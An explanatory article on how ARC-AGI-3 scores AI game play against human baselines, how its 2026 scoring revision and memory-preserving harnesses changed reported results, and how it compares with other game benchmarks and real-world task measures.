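| 100 | 20% | 4% |

The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from people playing a game for the first time, so, unlike the shortest path in SPL, it includes the actions they took to learn how the game works.

Only moves in the game count as actions, so a model can reason for an hour, or write a program that simulates the game, without lowering its score. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game the model needs. Atari 100k similarly limits an agent's practice but not its computation.

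A game's score is the average of its level scores, weighted by level number, so later levels count for more. The game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed. In a game with five levels, a player who finishes only the first four can score at most (1 + 2 + 3 + 4)/15, or 66.7%. The total score is the average over all games.

To save money, the foundation stops a model once it has used five times as many actions as a human on a level. This makes little difference to the score, because finishing at that point would earn only 4% for the level.

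### The April 2026 revision

The baseline was originally the second-best player on each level, which made luck too important. In at least one level, an early choice that the player had no way to judge could rule out the shortest solution. In April 2026 the foundation switched to the median player among those who completed the level, taking the slower of the middle two when the number of players is even.

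Suppose four people complete a level in 20, 24, 36 and 50 actions. The old baseline is 24 and the new one is 36, so an AI system that takes 48 actions scores 25% under the old rule and 56% under the new one. The foundation reports that the changes raised scores across the whole benchmark by only about half a percentage point.

The other change raised the maximum score on a level from 100% to 115%. Before this, a player who did badly on one level could not make up for it, even by easily beating the baseline on all the others.

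The foundation's descriptions of this cap are inconsistent. The formula in *ARC-AGI-3*, min(1.15, h/a)², caps the ratio before squaring it, so a level can score up to 1.15², or 132%. But the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both give a maximum of 115%, and a 14 April entry in the change log for ARC Prize's software records that the cap on the level score rose from 100% to 115%. The intended rule is therefore probably min(1.15, (h/a)²), which applies the cap after squaring.

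The order of the two steps can matter. Suppose an AI system completes the first four levels of a five-level game in half the human number of actions, but needs twice the human number on the last level:

| Rule | Score for the game |
|---|---|
| Original cap of 100% per level | 75% |
| Cap of 115% after squaring | 85% |
| Formula as printed | 96.5% |

Under either version of the new cap, a system can also score 100% on a game without matching human efficiency on every level. If the cap is applied after squaring, a system that earned 115% on each of the first four levels could use about 20% more actions than the baseline on the fifth and still score 100%.

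The forum user momom2 called the foundation's comparison of humans at 100% with AI below 1% "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers had chosen the measure to get that result. The objection is partly right, because each level's baseline excludes the people who failed it. Many people failed, so an average tester would score well below 100%. But the scoring rule cannot explain most of the gap at launch, because a model that completed every level with three times as many actions as the human baseline would still have scored 11%.

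### From below 1% to 100% in eight months

At launch, Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score on the semi-private games, 0.50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.40%, GPT-5.4 scored 0.20% and Grok 4.20 scored 0.10%. Scores began to rise in July. GPT-5.6 reached 7.8%, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports a score of 30.2% for that model on 24 July and wins in five public games that no model had beaten before.

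OpenAI then argued that the test had understated what GPT-5.6 could do. The Decoder reported that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action. The model's score tripled when OpenAI turned on two settings, one that retained the reasoning between turns and one that enabled *compaction*, which shortens a long history so that the model can keep working. With these settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of the public game cd82, while no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. Eight of the 11 people who tried that game had solved it.

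GPT-6 Astra, released in September, showed how much memory matters. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the model's results with two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning and compact the conversation. The table shows scores on the semi-private games at several levels of reasoning effort.

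| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. So a low score in the Standard harness doesn't show that the model couldn't work out the games. It may have worked out a rule but failed to write down what it needed for later turns.

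In the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, a very large improvement for models released about two months apart. The most widely shared comparison set Sol's 7.8% against a score of 99.9% for Astra, which TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out came from a different harness.

Several newer models have scored close to 100%. ARC Prize's *Results* gives 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2, both from November, and 100% for GPT-6.2. The page doesn't state which harness produced each score, but Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, gives separate scores in the Standard harness for some of the models:

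| Model | Standard harness | Score on the results page |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The scores of 100% and 97.5% came from provider adapters. Claude Fable 5.2 leads when every model uses the same simple harness, but GPT-6.2 Astra leads when it can use its developer's memory features.

### Which harness gives the fairer result?

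The Standard harness tests every developer's model under the same conditions, and the foundation believes that a future system with general intelligence should be able to solve the games in that harness. The Provider Adapter is arguably closer to the conditions for human testers, who remembered their earlier moves and thoughts without having to write them down.

At launch, the foundation planned to publish official scores from a single minimal set-up and to put results from other harnesses on a separate community leaderboard. It now reports results from both harnesses. François Chollet, who designed the benchmark, accepts general settings that are available to all of a developer's customers, but rejects harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format.

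Before launch, a team at Duke University built a harness using a few of the public games. The harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of the game tr87, which shows that the model could read the grids and use the controls well enough to win. In another game, bp35, the model scored 0% with or without the harness, which suggests that the team had built in strategies that worked only in certain games.

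In a third set-up, PRO-LONG, Astra could also write and run programs. In a maze game with guards and moving patrols, it wrote a program to find routes, then added others for fighting and for predicting the patrols' movements. It used another program to check its predictions against what happened. Human testers had no such tools, so ARC Prize treats these results as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

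### What the foundation concludes

With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. The foundation concludes that Astra has surpassed human action efficiency on this benchmark. Leading models tend either to fail to understand a game or to play it about as efficiently as a person. Before launch, the foundation had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even in games they could solve.

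Astra's notes help explain how it does this. During the game, it invented a compact notation to record the positions of objects, the effects of the controls and its plans. One note listed in order which coloured mechanisms to extend and which to retract. This is evidence that the model had formed a usable description of the rules, since an agent choosing moves at random would have no such plan to record.

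The foundation calls Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress towards generalisation, but doesn't claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence. It defines that as the ability to learn any skill a person can, just as efficiently. It notes that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. The foundation is developing ARC-AGI-4 and aims to launch it in early 2027. Faisal reports that it will test whether systems can come up with new ideas.

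The models may have trained on similar games. The foundation tries to keep such systems off its official leaderboard, but it cannot inspect developers' training data. A model with this training would still have to discover the rules of each private game, but its score would be weaker evidence that it could learn a very different kind of game.

Astra is also efficient only in the number of actions it takes, not in money. Its best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 per game. The foundation paid people about $13 per game attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

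### Reinforcement learning agents and language models in the same games

The balance between the two approaches has shifted over the foundation's competitions. StochasticGoose, a reinforcement learning entry from Tufa Labs, won a preview competition in summer 2025. Its network learned to predict which actions would change the screen, so the agent wasted fewer moves on keys and clicks that did nothing. It completed 18 levels and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The runner-up, which scored 6.71%, built a map of the screens it had seen and the actions that connected them. Both entries mainly searched through as many actions as they could.

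The leading language models scored below 1% when the full benchmark came out the following March. They played different games, so the scores are not directly comparable, but the results show that systematic exploration could make some progress in games of this kind at a time when language models made almost none.

By December 2026, language models were also doing well in the competition. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent built on the open model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. The agent uses a short series of actions to test an idea about a game, then records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, running for nine hours on one graphics processor without internet access.

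Frieder didn't train any of the model's parameters on the test games, and the agent has no learned policy for exploring. It learns about a game only through its context and files. However, one of the submitted versions switched after six hours to parameters that Frieder had trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the final competition with a score of 72.56%, and that nobody has yet won the $700,000 grand prize for ARC-AGI-3.

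*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tests language models in six game environments taken from RL research. The easiest tasks take an untrained person a few seconds, while the hardest game, NetHack, can take years to master. The models of the time had some success in the easier games and made very little progress in NetHack. Several did worse when they received images of the game. These results are out of date because the models are two years old, but they show why an evaluator should test text and images separately.

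A more direct contest is gg-bench, which Verma, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Measuring General Intelligence with Generated Games* (2025). It works in four steps:

1. A language model invents a two-player game and writes down its rules.
2. The language model writes a program that runs the game.
3. An RL agent learns the game by playing against itself.
4. The language model under test reads the rules and plays against the RL agent, receiving the current position and a list of legal moves at each turn.

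The score is the share of games the language model wins. In 2025, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7% to 9% of their games. Models that reason at length before answering, such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, won 31% to 36%.

Each RL agent had practised one game many times, while the language model had only read the rules, so these losses don't show that the agents were better at games in general. The contest measures how far reasoning from the rules can make up for a lack of practice. The win rate also depends on how well each agent learned, which may vary between games, so a language model could beat a poorly trained agent without playing well.

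Evaluators can produce new gg-bench games on demand, so the model being tested is less likely to have trained on them. But a language model generates the games, and it may tend to produce variations on games in its training data. ARC-AGI-3's designers made each game by hand and tested it on people, which is slower but gives better evidence that the games are varied and playable.

### Games that people make for people

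ARC-AGI-3 deliberately leaves out language and cultural knowledge. *AI GameStore* (Ying and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes judging general intelligence by how well a system learns and plays the whole range of games that people design for other people, compared with human players with the same amount of experience.

The argument is about coverage, which was also the weak point of claims based on the 57 Atari games. People have made games about trading, building, deception, music and much else, and they keep making new ones. A sample from all of these would test a wider range of human abilities than a set one laboratory designed around its own theory of intelligence.

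As a first step, the researchers used language models to make simplified versions of 100 popular games from Apple's App Store and Steam, and people checked the results. Seven leading models then played short episodes of these games. The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games. They had particular trouble with games that required memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves.

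These results are from early 2026, before the rapid gains on ARC-AGI-3, so they are weak evidence about today's models. Choosing games from popularity charts favours ones that are entertaining and easy to sell, and a game can become popular because it takes almost no skill. A simplified copy may also lose some of what made the original demanding.

### Does skill in games carry over to other tasks?

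ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* argues that the ARC-AGI-3 games, like real-world tasks, require players to deal with novelty and ambiguity, to plan and to adapt. This is a reason to expect some transfer from the games to real-world tasks, but it isn't evidence of transfer, because two tasks can both require planning and still need very different knowledge.

Skill doesn't always carry over even between the foundation's own benchmarks. The table shows three models' scores on the still puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 and the games of ARC-AGI-3:

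| Model | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 83.9% | 72.4% |

The model with the best score on the still puzzles has the worst score in the games. Part of this difference probably comes from the harness, since GPT-5.6 did much better once it could keep its reasoning. A still puzzle doesn't require a model to remember anything between turns, so this kind of memory problem would not show up there.

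Judging GPT-5.6 Sol's general reasoning by its game score of 7.8% would also badly underestimate it. The low score puzzled OpenAI because the model had already proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics.

High game scores can also overstate how well a model does other work. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both have top scores above 97% on ARC-AGI-3, but on the Remote Labor Index, which uses real freelance projects, Astra passed about 21% and Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%. The small difference between their top game scores didn't predict that Fable 5.2 would pass about twice as many projects as Astra. Fable 5.2 also led Astra in the Standard harness, by 81.2% to 62.7%, but two models are far too few to show that scores in this harness predict success at work.

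A freelance project may depend on professional knowledge, taste or an understanding of what the client wants. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to exclude professional knowledge, and its games don't call for taste or involve a client. Players also learn at once when they have completed a level, whereas a freelancer often has to judge whether the work is good enough.

All of this evidence comes from comparing finished models that differ in many ways, so it cannot show whether getting better at games makes a model better at anything else. To find out, researchers would have to train one copy of a model further on games and another copy by the same amount on something else, then compare the two on tasks that are not games.
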